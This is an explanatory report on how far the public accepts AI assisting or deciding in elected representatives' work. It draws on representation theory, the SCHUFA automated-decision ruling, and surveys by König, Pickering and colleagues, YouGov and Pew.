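# How far people accept AI doing the work of elected representatives

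## The work of a representative and what it means to hand it to AI

Voters choose an elected representative to speak and decide for them in a public body such as a parliament or a city council. Representatives have quickly taken up artificial intelligence (AI) that summarises and writes text, often without saying so. Researchers found AI-written text in up to 15% of parliamentary speeches in the United Kingdom and Sweden, none of it disclosed to voters, according to Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026). The Economist reported that a detection tool flagged as AI-written as much as 20% of what members say on the floor of Canada's House of Commons. When Ritchie and Baxter asked members about this figure for *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), some denied using AI for their statements, and others said they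 found it useful for research. The Liberal member Greg Fergus thought it a poor tool for people who are supposed to represent their constituents.

Similarly, people accept AI far more readily in some parts of a representative's job than in others, and least where AI would make the decisions.

### The tasks, from research to the vote

Representatives' daily work looks much the same in a national parliament and on a county board. *Representative Bodies in the AI Era Vol 1* lists tasks such as meeting constituents, seeking expert analysis, drafting and delivering speeches, questioning witnesses and voting. Most of this work falls under five functions, ordered from the furthest from public authority to the closest.

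A representative's work starts with research, which means finding out what a bill would do, what the evidence is and who objects. *The role of AI in parliaments*, by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, describes uses of AI for this, such as comparing a draft law with existing law to find contradictions, or grouping the public's submissions to a committee by theme. Drafting produces speeches, questions, motions and amendments, which have no effect until a member speaks or tables them. Replies to constituents go out in the member's name and can commit the member to a position. They also include casework, such as help with a benefit claim or a visa. Deliberation means weighing arguments with other members, in committee or in the chamber, with some chance of changing one's mind. Voting turns this work into a binding decision.

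Ordering the tasks by closeness to authority is useful because each step up leaves less room for someone else to catch a mistake. The order does not measure importance, since a mishandled letter about a deportation may matter more to the person who wrote it than any vote that year.

### Who answers to whom

Political scientists describe parliamentary government as a chain of delegation. In *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003) traced four links across Western Europe: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Members also delegate outside this chain, to the researchers, caseworkers and speechwriters they hire. These aides answer to the member. Voters cannot dismiss them directly, but can hold the member responsible for their work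 and vote the member out.

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, in work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, separates two senses of "answering": explaining what one did and why, and facing punishment for doing it badly. A member who voted on an AI tool's advice can still lose the seat at an election, but may have no reasons to offer beyond the advice itself.

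People have long disputed how far a representative should rely on anyone else's judgment. In 1774 Edmund Burke, newly elected for Bristol, rejected the idea that voters could bind their member with instructions. He argued in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a representative owes constituents "not his industry only, but his judgment". He saw no reason in a system where "one set of men deliberate, and another decide", with the deciders perhaps three hundred miles from anyone who had heard the arguments. Theorists now call a representative who follows constituents' wishes a delegate, and one who follows their own judgment, as Burke wanted, a trustee.

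Hanna Pitkin, whose book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) shaped the modern debate, thought both sides were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* explains Pitkin's view that representatives must act independently, yet the people they represent must in some sense act through them. According to an older version of the entry, Pitkin concluded that we should judge representatives by the reasons they give when they go against their constituents' preferences.

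The two ideals lead to different complaints about AI. If a member's job is to carry out constituents' wishes, software that read every letter and accurately reported what people wanted might do part of the job better than the member, and the worry would be about accuracy. If the member owes voters judgment, handing that judgment to a machine violates the obligation even when the machine judges well. Andrew Rehfeld, another theorist in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, separates three things that the old dispute combines: whose good a representative aims at, whose judgment the representative relies on, and how much the representative fears sanctions such as losing the next election. A member could aim at the national good and worry constantly about re-election while taking every judgment from a third party, such as an AI adviser.

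### Assistance and delegation

From here on, *assistance* means that AI supplies information, text or advice and a human makes the decision. *Delegation* means that AI makes the decision, or that its output takes effect without a human judging it. This meaning is narrower than the one in the chain from voters to civil servants, and it is unrelated to being a "delegate".

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, built their surveys of the British and Japanese public around nearly the same contrast. They asked about AI helping members of parliament make better decisions, and separately about AI or robots deciding in politicians' place. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so people who like one idea tend to like the other, but many do not. Pickering and colleagues keep the questions apart because they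 think parliamentary work depends on a "legible human chain of responsibility to constituents", which matters less when an office processes forms.

Every one of the five functions can fall on either side.

| Function | Assistance | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Research | AI lists the arguments about a bill and a researcher checks them against the sources | The office works from an AI summary that nobody has checked |
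| Drafting | AI drafts a motion and the member considers it before tabling it | The office tables whatever AI produces |
| Replies to constituents | AI drafts a letter and a caseworker reads and approves it | Software sends its own replies |
| Deliberation | AI sets out objections, which the member weighs | The member argues whatever position AI generates |
| Voting | AI recommends a vote and the member weighs the reasons | The recommendation settles the vote |

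The software may be identical in both columns. The difference is what a human does with its output, which is hard for outsiders to see and sometimes hard even for people in the office. Three cases show how well the definitions work.

Suppose an AI's summary of a bill omits one side's arguments. The member reads it, thinks and decides how to vote, so the AI has assisted with the vote. But the member cannot weigh arguments they have never seen. The member delegated the choice of what to consider, because nobody reviewed what the AI had selected. If a researcher had compared the summary with the original submissions, the selection would have been assistance too.

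An AI-drafted speech that a member reads out unedited may be better than an edited one, though it looks worse, because what matters is whether the member judged the draft. A member who studies it the night before and agrees with all of it has judged it, even if they change nothing. One who only swaps three adjectives on the way into the chamber has let software choose the position that goes on the record. The figures from Canada, Britain and Sweden can't show whether members thought about their speeches first, because detection tools only estimate where a text came from.

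The hardest of the three is a vote recommendation that the member always follows. European data protection law has dealt with something close to it. In the case behind *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only assisted its clients by sending information, and that they made the actual decisions. The court looked instead at how clients used the score. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), scoring counts as an automated decision in so far as clients give it "a determining role" in granting credit. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that this conclusion rested on a factual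 finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

That rule protects individuals from automated decisions about themselves. It does not cover votes in parliament, but its reasoning also applies to them. If a recommendation settles every vote, it has a determining role, whatever the office calls it.

Two members might each follow two hundred AI recommendations in a row, one after reading the bills and agreeing, the other without opening them, and their voting records would be the same. Members of many parliaments also vote with their party nearly every time, on the advice of its whips, the colleagues who organise its votes. Constant agreement is therefore evidence of delegation, but not proof. Better evidence would come from asking the member to state the best case against a recommendation, or from inserting a bad recommendation to see whether anybody noticed.

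British law uses a looser test. The Data Protection Act's section on police and similar uses, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This wording came fully into force in February 2026. The test depends on what counts as "meaningful", and the *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data regulator, reported evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, points to a body of research in which human reviewers frequently rubber-stamp an algorithm's output, a habit known as automation bias.

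In *Human autonomy and oversight*, the IPU sorts human supervision of AI in parliaments into three kinds. With a human in the loop, a person mediates every decision. With a human on the loop, people shape the system during development and then monitor it as it runs. A human in command looks beyond the system to its wider social and legal effects. An office that lets software answer letters and reviews a sample each Friday has a human on the loop and has delegated the replies. Putting a human in the loop is safer only if that person reads what they approve. In *Risks and challenges*, the IPU advises parliaments to be extremely cautious for now about introducing AI at all into the core systems of lawmaking.

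### What human aides already do

An obvious objection is that members have long relied on other people to write most of their speeches and letters. They read out what speechwriters give them and sign what caseworkers draft. Lobbyists have written American legislation word for word, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Replies written by people are not always attentive either. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026), an opinion piece by someone who worked in a British MP's office for 18 months, describes constituents who sent campaign emails with one click, received bulk responses and then complained that the responses were generic. By the definitions above, a member who signs such letters unread has handed the judgment to staff. If that is acceptable, it is unclear why handing it to AI would not be.

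Part of the answer is that when a caseworker approves a letter the member never sees, a human has still exercised judgment, and the member chose that person and can question them. If the member asks why a briefing left out the tenants' objections, an aide can try to remember, admit to having run out of time, or show embarrassment. A chatbot will answer the same question fluently, but its answer is new text that may not describe what caused the omission. Aides also know that the member can dismiss them. The member can cancel a software subscription too, which may worry the supplier but does not affect the tool.

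A member answers to voters for the office's work whether or not AI does it, but the explanation for that work can be lost. SCHUFA refused, on grounds of trade secrecy, to say which factors went into the credit score and how much weight each had. The German court that referred the case saw that if only the lender's decision counted, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and, as the CJEU recounts, the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information. A member's office that buys a closed AI product could end up in the lender's position. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* observes that organisations can answer as collectives for failures that people within them cause, so the supplier could still be held accountable. But a software company would answer to its customers, regulators and the courts, and voters could not remove it.

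The other difference is scale. Offices rely on many different aides, but one AI supplier may serve hundreds of offices. Suppose, for illustration, that any given briefing has a one in ten chance of missing an important objection to a bill. If ten committee members rely on ten aides who work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same summary from the same tool, the chance is one in ten. On average, one member is badly briefed in both cases. The shared tool makes it less likely that anyone is badly briefed, but when it misses the objection, all ten members miss it and no colleague can correct them in debate. Real offices fall between these extremes, because aides already share party briefings and parliamentary research services, and offices that put different questions to the same model will get different answers.

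The comparison is also becoming less clear-cut because aides use AI. Davey recounts that in November 2026, No. 10, the British prime minister's office, had to issue a statement after a photograph showed a special adviser using ChatGPT to edit a speech. Voters usually get a mixture of human and AI work, and the question is who in the office judged the result.

### Three grounds for accepting a decision

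People can accept a decision they dislike if they think it is legitimate, and researchers distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens being heard, as when tenants send evidence on a housing bill and the committee reads it. Throughput legitimacy comes from a fair and open process, as when members debate the bill in public and the record shows how each one voted. Output legitimacy comes from good results, for instance if rents become more affordable after the bill passes.

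AI could strengthen or weaken any of the three. Software that groups ten thousand submissions may help more citizens be heard, or may hide the one submission that fits no group. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2022) argues that AI shifts the overall emphasis towards output, because the case for using it is nearly always that it gets better results. It also argues that the most serious consequences are for throughput, because AI changes how decisions are made. This reasoning draws on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who argues that AI optimises towards goals set in advance, while democratic politics has to work out what the goals should be. Her argument fits a system for predicting benefit fraud better than it fits a current chatbot, which can debate the goals as well. It still applies to chatbots in one respect, because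 even a very good discussion of what a country should want does not settle the matter unless the people entitled to settle it take part.

### What surveys can measure

Evidence on how far the public accepts AI doing representatives' work comes mostly from three study designs. One is the single survey item, which measures how many people agree with a statement, as worded, at that time. The wording can badly distort the results. For example, surveys by IE University in Spain asked whether people favoured cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI. König warns that a yes may express a wish for fewer politicians and have little to do with AI.

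A randomised vignette experiment gives people a short description of a case and varies a detail at random. For example, half might read that a member's aide wrote a reply, and half that AI wrote it. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in average trust larger than chance would produce is the effect of that detail. The design establishes cause, but only for reactions to an imagined member, measured minutes later. A conjoint experiment is similar but varies several features at once, so researchers can compare how much each one matters.

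In a panel survey, researchers question the same people repeatedly over months or years. They can then see whether individuals changed their minds and whether the change came before or after they started using AI, which a one-off survey can't show. A panel survey alone can't establish that using AI caused the change, and people who lose interest drop out. Pollsters also use the term "online panel" for a standing pool of volunteers, like the one König drew on in Germany. A survey of such a pool tracks individuals over time only if the researchers go back to the same people.

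## How surveys find the line between advising and deciding

To find a threshold, researchers have to ask the same people about several uses of AI that give it different amounts of authority. König did this in Germany in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, according to a companion article on the same data, *Populismus versus majoritärer Relativismus* (König 2022). The survey company respondi recruited 1,115 people aged 18 to 74 from its online panel, using quotas for age, gender and region to make the sample resemble the population. König removed people who failed an attention check, rushed through the questions or failed a final question about honesty, which left 925.

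### Six uses, from paperwork to standing for election

Respondents first read a short description of AI, with real examples from outside politics in which it assisted professionals or replaced them. They then rated six uses of AI from 1 to 5, bearing in mind that the technology would probably improve:

1. performing routine administrative tasks
2. performing complex administrative tasks
3. informing political decisions, for example in ministries
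4. assisting members of parliament with their decisions
5. taking decisions in place of politicians
6. standing as a candidate in elections

The last one had a precedent, because an AI had run for mayor in a district of Tokyo in 2018.

Average support fell as the AI's authority rose. Only routine administration scored above 3, the midpoint of the scale, and the last two uses scored very low. If a score below the midpoint counts as not accepting a use, the average respondent stopped accepting AI at complex administration, two steps before the first use involving a member of parliament. Support fell further, from low to very low, between advising and deciding.

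Judging by the order of the list, people also seem to mind how close AI comes to political power, whatever it does there. In the first two uses AI does the work itself, while in the next two it only informs or assists. If people cared only about whether AI advises or decides, they would have preferred AI that helps members of parliament to AI that performs complex administrative tasks, but they did not. Some administrative tasks involve no real decision, which may explain part of this.

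About 10% of respondents were open to the most far-reaching uses, similar to the share who intended at the time to vote for Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party. König averaged each person's answers to the last two questions and counted everyone who scored 3 or higher. This includes people who chose the middle answer twice but excludes someone who gave 4 to AI taking decisions and 1 to AI standing for election, since their average is 2.5. The 10% figure is therefore rough, but it is far below the roughly 45% of Germans who approved when IE University asked about giving parliamentary seats to an AI.

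### What makes the six uses a scale

Falling averages do not prove that individuals have thresholds, because the averages would look the same if the people who accept AI decisions were a different group from those who accept AI advice. König therefore tested whether the six items form a Mokken scale. In a perfect Mokken scale, anyone who accepts a demanding use also accepts every milder one. Real answers never fit perfectly, so the method compares the number of exceptions with the number expected by chance.

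Suppose that, of 100 people, 50 accept AI advice to politicians and 10 accept AI decisions. If the two opinions had nothing to do with each other, half of the 10 people who accept decisions would reject advice, which makes 5 people with the "wrong" pattern. Now suppose that only 1 person has it:

| | Accept AI decisions | Reject AI decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept AI advice | 9 | 41 | 50 |
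| Reject AI advice | 1 | 49 | 50 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The coefficient of scalability, H, is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected exceptions, so here it is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. H would be 1 with no exceptions and 0 with the expected 5. The one respondent who was an exception might believe that politicians would twist good advice, or might have ticked the wrong box.

For a longer list, the method adds up the observed exceptions across all pairs of items and divides the total by the sum of the expected exceptions. When items have five answer options, the method splits each item into four steps, such as scoring at least 3, and counts exceptions among the steps. König found that the six uses formed a strong scale, which by convention means an H of at least 0.5, or at most half as many exceptions as unrelated opinions would have produced.

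A strong scale makes it reasonable to speak of a person's threshold, the point at which they stop accepting a role for AI. In the table, 49 people reject both advice and decisions, 41 accept only advice, and 9 accept both. Only one person's answers don't fit a single threshold. A researcher can likewise summarise someone's six answers as one position on the scale without losing much information.

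But H does not show where on the ladder people stop, or how many stop there. In another hypothetical country, 50 out of 100 people accept advice and 40 accept decisions, including 4 who accept decisions but reject advice. If the two opinions were unrelated, 20 people would accept decisions but reject advice, so H is 1 − 4/20, again 0.8. Only 14 people in this country accept advice and reject decisions, compared with 41 in the first. Both publics see deciding as the more demanding use, but the line between advising and deciding matters to far fewer people in the second. Measuring the drop in acceptance requires comparing how many people accept each use.

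König also ran a principal component analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. It sorted the six uses into three pairs: administration, assisting political decisions and replacing politicians. This result is consistent with a clear break between advising and deciding, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because items with similar average scores tend to correlate more strongly for purely statistical reasons, and neighbouring uses in this list have similar scores. Who accepts the replacement of politicians is better evidence that people treat it differently.

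### Who accepts AI at each level

König measured support for five ideas of what democracy should be. People with a liberal-democratic idea value a plurality of views and the chance to keep contesting decisions. Technocrats want experts to find the best policy. Populists believe that the people have one true will, which politics should carry out directly. People with a post-democratic idea prefer to leave governing to professional politicians. Majoritarian relativists think that the people have no true will and that politics should deliver whatever most of them want at the moment. Most people held several of these ideas to some degree.

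These ideas barely predicted support for using AI in administration or to assist political decisions. General optimism about AI outside politics was by far the strongest predictor of that support.

The pattern changed at the top level, where the more people supported liberal democracy, the less they accepted AI in place of politicians. This was the strongest association with any idea of democracy. Populists were also less accepting, while post-democrats and majoritarian relativists were more so. Optimism still raised support, but its coefficient was less than half as large as at the lower levels. Together, König's predictors explained 41% of the variation in answers about administration, 35% for assistance and only 16% for replacing politicians.

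In the companion article, König estimated the size of these associations by comparing the 10% who were open to AI decisions with everyone else, holding other attitudes constant. Each extra point of support for majoritarian relativism roughly doubled the odds of belonging to the 10%. Each extra point for pluralism nearly halved them, and each extra point for populism cut them by about a third. One of the statements that measured pluralism was that elected politicians should debate important questions among themselves before deciding, and people who agree strongly with that would understandably not want a machine to decide.

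Majoritarian relativism resembles an extreme version of the delegate model, in which a representative simply carries out what constituents want. Someone who sees the job that way has less reason to insist that a human do it. Populists also want politics to follow the public closely, and the two attitudes had a correlation of 0.6. Yet relativists lean towards AI and populists lean against it. König's explanation is that populists believe in one true popular will, which does not fit with an optimising machine remote from citizens, whereas relativists will accept any method that gives people what they ask for.

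After accounting for general views of AI, König found no association at any level between favouring rule by experts and welcoming rule by AI, though many theorists had expected one. König suggests that people who favour expert rule have human experts in mind. Another possible explanation comes from research König cites by the political scientist Eri Bertsou, which found that citizens want independent experts to design and implement policy but not to take the decisions. If people draw the same line for human experts as for AI, part of their objection to AI decisions has nothing to do with machines, and they may want someone they elected to decide.

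Of König's measures of political support, only dissatisfaction with how democracy works was linked to greater acceptance of AI in place of politicians, and only weakly. Women favoured AI in administration less than men did, while older and more educated people favoured it more, possibly because they had less reason to fear for their own jobs.

These results come from one survey at one time, so they can't establish that ideas of democracy cause views of AI. König thinks it less plausible that views of AI shape ideas of democracy, because people form their basic political attitudes long before they think about AI in parliament. König also estimates that something the survey left out would have to account for about 45% of the post-democratic association, the most fragile of the highly significant ones, to overturn that result.

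### A sharp line in Britain and a faint one in Japan

In November 2024, Pickering and colleagues put a shorter version of König's questions to YouGov's online panel in the UK and Rakuten Insight's in Japan. Respondents thought about how AI might advance over the next few years, then rated two statements about its use in politics from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). The first was about AI helping members of parliament "to take better decisions", and the second was about "AI or robots" taking decisions in politicians' place. The main analysis covers 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan.

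The two countries are easier to compare if the gap between the answers is expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. A half-point gap means more where most people answer alike than where their answers vary widely.

| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean support for AI assisting (standard deviation) | 2.12 (1.21) | 2.48 (1.11) |
| Mean support for AI deciding (standard deviation) | 1.40 (0.86) | 2.21 (1.11) |
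| Gap in points | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Gap in standard deviations | about 0.7 | about 0.24 |

Dividing the UK gap of 0.72 by the typical spread across the two questions, 1.05, gives about 0.7. For Japan, dividing 0.27 by 1.11 gives about 0.24. The distinction between advising and deciding is therefore about a third as strong in Japan as in the UK. It still exists in Japan, since a gap of 0.27 is far too large to be chance with more than 2,000 respondents.

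Japanese respondents scored 0.36 points higher than British ones on AI that assists and 0.81 points higher on AI that decides, though neither public is keen on either use. People in Japan distinguish less sharply between the two uses because they are less hostile to AI decisions than people in Britain and only slightly warmer to AI advice.

In Britain, almost half of respondents gave AI assistance the lowest score, and nearly four in five gave AI decisions the lowest score. The averages imply that everyone else scored around 3 on both questions, so those who did not refuse outright were about equally lukewarm about the two uses. The difference between advising and deciding therefore comes almost entirely from the additional respondents, roughly three in ten, who refused AI decisions outright.

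The predictors of support partly match those König found. In both countries, people who saw AI as beneficial were more supportive of both AI assistance and AI decisions, and people who found it frightening were less supportive of both. As in Germany, a good opinion of AI was less strongly linked to support for AI decisions than to support for AI assistance. In the UK, each extra point of agreement that AI has beneficial applications was associated with 0.23 points more support for assistance and 0.08 points more for decisions. In Japan, the figures were 0.18 and 0.07.

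Such a fall can occur simply because most people choose the lowest score, which leaves little variation to predict. This may well explain some of the pattern in Britain and Germany, but it cannot explain the pattern in Japan, where answers to the two questions were equally spread out. Japan also had an exception to the pattern, as people's feeling that they knew how AI could help them mattered as much for decisions as for assistance.

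British graduates distinguished more sharply than non-graduates between AI assistance and AI decisions. After allowing for attitudes to AI, their support was 0.13 points higher for assistance, though this difference was only weakly significant, and 0.16 points lower for decisions, so the gap between the two was almost 0.3 points wider among graduates. In Japan, graduates did not differ from non-graduates on assistance but were 0.10 points less supportive of AI decisions. Older people in Japan were less supportive of both uses, with support falling by very roughly half a point between the ages of 20 and 70. In Britain, age was related only to support for AI decisions. Women were less supportive than men in both countries, but in Britain most of the difference disappeared after allowing for attitudes to AI.

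People who trusted government more were more supportive of AI assistance in both countries, but more supportive of AI decisions only in Japan. Pickering and colleagues seem to overstate the importance of trust when they call it a powerful determinant. In Britain, after controlling for attitudes to AI, support for assistance was 0.3 points higher among people at the top of the seven-point trust scale than among those at the bottom. The equivalent difference for the question of whether AI is beneficial was 1.4 points.

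### What else the answers could mean

In the British and Japanese survey, the two statements differ in who decides, but the second also refers to "AI or robots" where the first mentions only AI. The word "robots" suggests a physical machine in parliament, which some people will reject for reasons unrelated to delegation. Pickering and colleagues cite evidence that the Japanese are more comfortable with robots, so the wording might lower British scores and raise Japanese ones, producing some of the difference between the countries. König's German questions about AI decisions and elections both mention robots too, so the German results do not help rule this out. A researcher could easily test the effect of the wording by asking a random half of respondents about "AI" alone.

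Only the first statement also mentions "better" decisions, so some people who preferred assistance may have been responding to that benefit rather than to the assistance itself. And since everyone rated both statements, the contrast between them may have encouraged people to give different answers.

Another weakness of the scale is that the question asks how far people "support or oppose" each use, but the lowest answer is "Do not support at all". Someone who strongly opposes AI in parliament has to choose it, and someone who doesn't much care might choose it too. The middle of this scale arguably means moderate support, whereas the middle of a scale from "oppose" to "support" would mean neutrality. A press release about the study, Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*, states that 80% of British respondents "oppose" letting AI or robots make political decisions, but respondents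 could not choose that answer. The release also claims that people in both countries are clear that support tools are fine, although almost half of the British respondents gave these tools the lowest score.

A different British question suggests that much of the refusal is real opposition. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 5,708 adults whether it was acceptable or unacceptable for a government minister to regularly use AI chatbots to help make decisions. If the published shares follow YouGov's usual order, from most acceptable to least with "don't know" last, 14% found this acceptable (3% firmly), 75% found it unacceptable (52% firmly) and 11% didn't know. Most respondents therefore rejected a use of AI that counts as assistance, which casts doubt on the idea that the British public is happy with AI as long as it only advises. Ministers are not ordinary members of parliament, and "regularly"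 may have put people off, but the result makes it hard to read the British scores as indifference.

Pickering and colleagues left out people who answered "don't know" to or skipped any question used in the analysis. This removed 332 of 1,322 respondents in the UK, a quarter of the sample, and 494 of 2,611 in Japan, nearly a fifth. This is a loss for a study of thresholds, because people who are unsure about a use may be the ones closest to the line.

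The British figures show how much the missing people could matter. Suppose that 79% of the 990 gave AI decisions the lowest score. The share in the full sample would be about 59% if none of the 332 missing people would have done the same, and about 84% if all of them would have. The same calculation for AI assistance, starting from 48%, gives a range of about 36% to 61%. So the survey is firm evidence that most British adults give AI decisions no support, but it does not show whether most feel the same about assistance.

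Pickering and colleagues found no statistically significant link in Japan between political ideology and support for AI in politics, as their results section acknowledges. The claim in their introduction that right-wing views there go with less support is therefore best ignored, as is their later suggestion that Japanese conservatives may find AI disruptive. The Japanese coefficients for ideology, on a scale from 0 to 10, lie between −0.003 and −0.02, so even the largest would amount to only a fifth of a point between the far left and the far right. In Britain, people on the right were somewhat more supportive of both uses, with a difference of about 0.4 points between the two extremes.

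### Comparing research, drafting, replies and votes

Both surveys treat AI assistance to members of parliament as a single category. A respondent who rates it 2 might accept AI that finds contradictions in a bill but strongly object to AI that recommends a vote. No known survey from 2025 or 2026 separately measures the same people's views on using AI for research, drafting, replies to constituents and voting recommendations.

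The nearest comparison is with US election campaigns. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a national survey about campaigns' growing use of AI, commissioned by the AAPC Foundation, which is linked to the American Association of Political Consultants. As the title indicates, voters were uncomfortable with the most public-facing uses. Campaigns do not govern anyone, so the finding may not carry over to elected officials. If it does, it complicates the idea that tasks can be ranked on a single scale. Speeches and letters are visible but bind nobody, while a voting recommendation stays inside the office and may settle the vote. People who object to AI they can see would rank these tasks differently from people who object to AI with power.

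Other surveys cover one part of a representative's job, communicating with constituents. IDEA (2025), a democracy institute at Ohio State University, surveyed Americans and concluded that they are willing to try new ways of communicating with their members of Congress, especially if these are authentic, transparent and consequential. In Britain, YouGov (2025) asked 7,351 adults whether they would rather contact their MP through an AI chatbot of the MP or by existing methods. Someone who prefers email may still find the chatbot acceptable, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of the question about ministers, even though YouGov asked both within two days.

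Any ordering of the four tasks is therefore pieced together from separate studies, with different samples, countries, dates and wording. Suppose one survey finds that 60% of people accept AI drafting and another finds that 40% accept AI replies. The gap might come from the tasks or from any other difference between the surveys. Even if both figures are right for the same public, they show little about how each person's two opinions are related. Of 100 people, anywhere from 0 to 40 could accept replies but reject drafting, and the number would be 16 if the two opinions were unrelated. H could therefore be 1, or it could be far below zero, which would mean that the people who accept AI replies are mostly the ones who reject AI drafting.

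A survey could ask about both assistance and delegation for each of a representative's five functions with only ten questions. If the two questions about each function differed only in who judges the AI's output, and respondents saw all ten in random order, researchers could test whether people have one threshold for the whole job or a separate one for each function.

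## Research and drafting

Before speaking in a debate, a member might ask AI to find and summarise the evidence, edit a speech they have already written, or write the whole speech from a one-line prompt. All three count as assistance if the member judges the result, but they leave the member different amounts of work. A member who asks only for research still has to form a view and put it into words, while one who asks for a finished speech may do neither.

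Politicians already distinguish between these uses. Among the Canadian members who spoke to Ritchie and Baxter, the Conservative Sandra Cobena called AI a great research tool that needs careful use, and her colleague Luc Berthold uses it for research and will borrow a really good sentence. The Liberal Ben Carr thought that generating an entire speech would be "somewhat problematic" but saw nothing wrong with using AI to collect one's thoughts. According to osna.fm's *Ethicist Warns*, the social ethicist Elmar Nass similarly accepts AI for gathering information and polishing phrases, but objects when it writes whole blocks of text or supplies the line of argument.

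### What surveys have asked

It is harder to tell whether the public agrees, because pollsters tend to ask about AI "helping" to write, which could mean anything from correcting punctuation to writing the whole text.

Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs* reports a June 2025 survey that asked 5,023 US adults how they would react to learning that AI had played a part in various things they had encountered. Seven in ten said they would like a political candidate less if they liked the candidate's speech and later found out that AI had helped write it, a worse reaction than in any other scenario.

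| What people learn about AI | View would worsen | View would not change |
|---|---|---|
| It helped write a candidate's speech | 71% | 25% |
| It will decide on their loan application | 57% | 35% |
| It wrote a news article they found informative | 56% | 36% |
| It made a painting they liked | 49% | 48% |
| It recommended their doctor's promising treatment | 45% | 41% |
| It was the customer service agent they talked to | 41% | 53% |
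| It created a song they liked | 38% | 58% |

AI decides on the loan but only helps with the speech, so if people cared only about the difference between assistance and delegation, the loan should have bothered them more. The comparison is rough because people rated a candidate in one case and their feelings about applying for a loan in the other, but it suggests that some kinds of AI assistance in politics are less welcome than AI decisions elsewhere.

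The penalty looks smaller in Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a May 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults. In it, 45% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI to write its website, adverts and canvassing scripts, 44% said it would make no difference and 11% said they would be more likely to. People can think less of a candidate and still vote for their party, which may explain part of the gap. They may also expect staff to write websites, whereas candidates deliver speeches themselves. Neither survey asked about politicians already in office.

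Pollsters have paid less attention to editing. In the same survey, 74% wanted campaigns always to disclose the use of AI to "write, edit, or generate" messages, but because the question combined these uses, we can't tell how many would want disclosure if AI had only edited the text. A Gallup survey about business adverts better separates early help from finished work. If businesses clearly disclose their use of AI, 75% of US adults find it acceptable for employees to brainstorm or create early drafts with it, and 53% find it acceptable for AI to create the final text, images or videos. Some of that gap may come from dislike of AI images, and adverts, unlike political messages, don't claim to express anyone's convictions.

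The closest general evidence on research is König's 2021 survey, in which Germans on average rated AI that informs political decisions below the midpoint of the scale. In Britain, three quarters of respondents told YouGov that ministers should not regularly use chatbots to help make decisions. However, someone who objects to that might still accept a chatbot that looks up unemployment figures.

### When people suspect the AI of taking sides

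An experiment in the United States shows that support for using AI in research depends partly on whether people think the AI is politically neutral. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 people who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to change their mind.

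Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided people into four groups:

- One group received no information about bias.
- One read a general caution that no AI system is perfectly neutral.
- One read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.
- One read a stronger version of that warning, with details of the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of Altman with a politician from the opposing party.

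Afterwards, people rated how far policymakers, such as members of Congress, should use AI tools to find information on subjects outside their expertise. The strongest warning was only a few sentences and a photograph, but it lowered support modestly, by 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.35). If answers followed a bell curve, a typical person who read this warning would rank about 41st from the bottom in support among 100 people who read no warning, instead of 50th.

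Support fell even though the question presented research favourably, describing policymakers who lack expertise and only want information. The same warning reduced people's own trust in chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations. People may mind a slanted source more when a politician relies on it, because a politician's mistakes affect everyone. However, the two confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the difference could be chance.

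DiGiuseppe and Robison designed the study mainly to measure persuasion, which the strongest warning cut by 28%. All participants therefore answered the question about policymakers just after a chatbot had argued with them for three rounds, which might have changed how they felt about AI in politics. The experiment had no matching questions about editing or writing, so we can't tell from it whether research is especially vulnerable to suspicions of bias, but it shows that approval of research can fall without any change in the task. If voters come to associate the main AI companies with one party, representatives who use AI only to look things up could lose support too.

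### How much AI-written text reaches parliament

Using AI for research leaves little trace in the parliamentary record, so attempts to measure politicians' use of AI have focused on the text itself. In September 2026, The Economist published an analysis that used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check comments, speeches and questions of more than 100 words from several legislatures' official records. Pangram flagged up to 20% of the Canadian texts from late 2025, the second-highest share among the countries compared. *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (Smith, 2026) gives the share as about a tenth for the UK House of Commons and higher for the House of Lords. Smith, a journalist in the Canadian parliament's press gallery, thought the Canadian estimate seemed high because detectors make mistakes and Canadian members recite many stock phrases.

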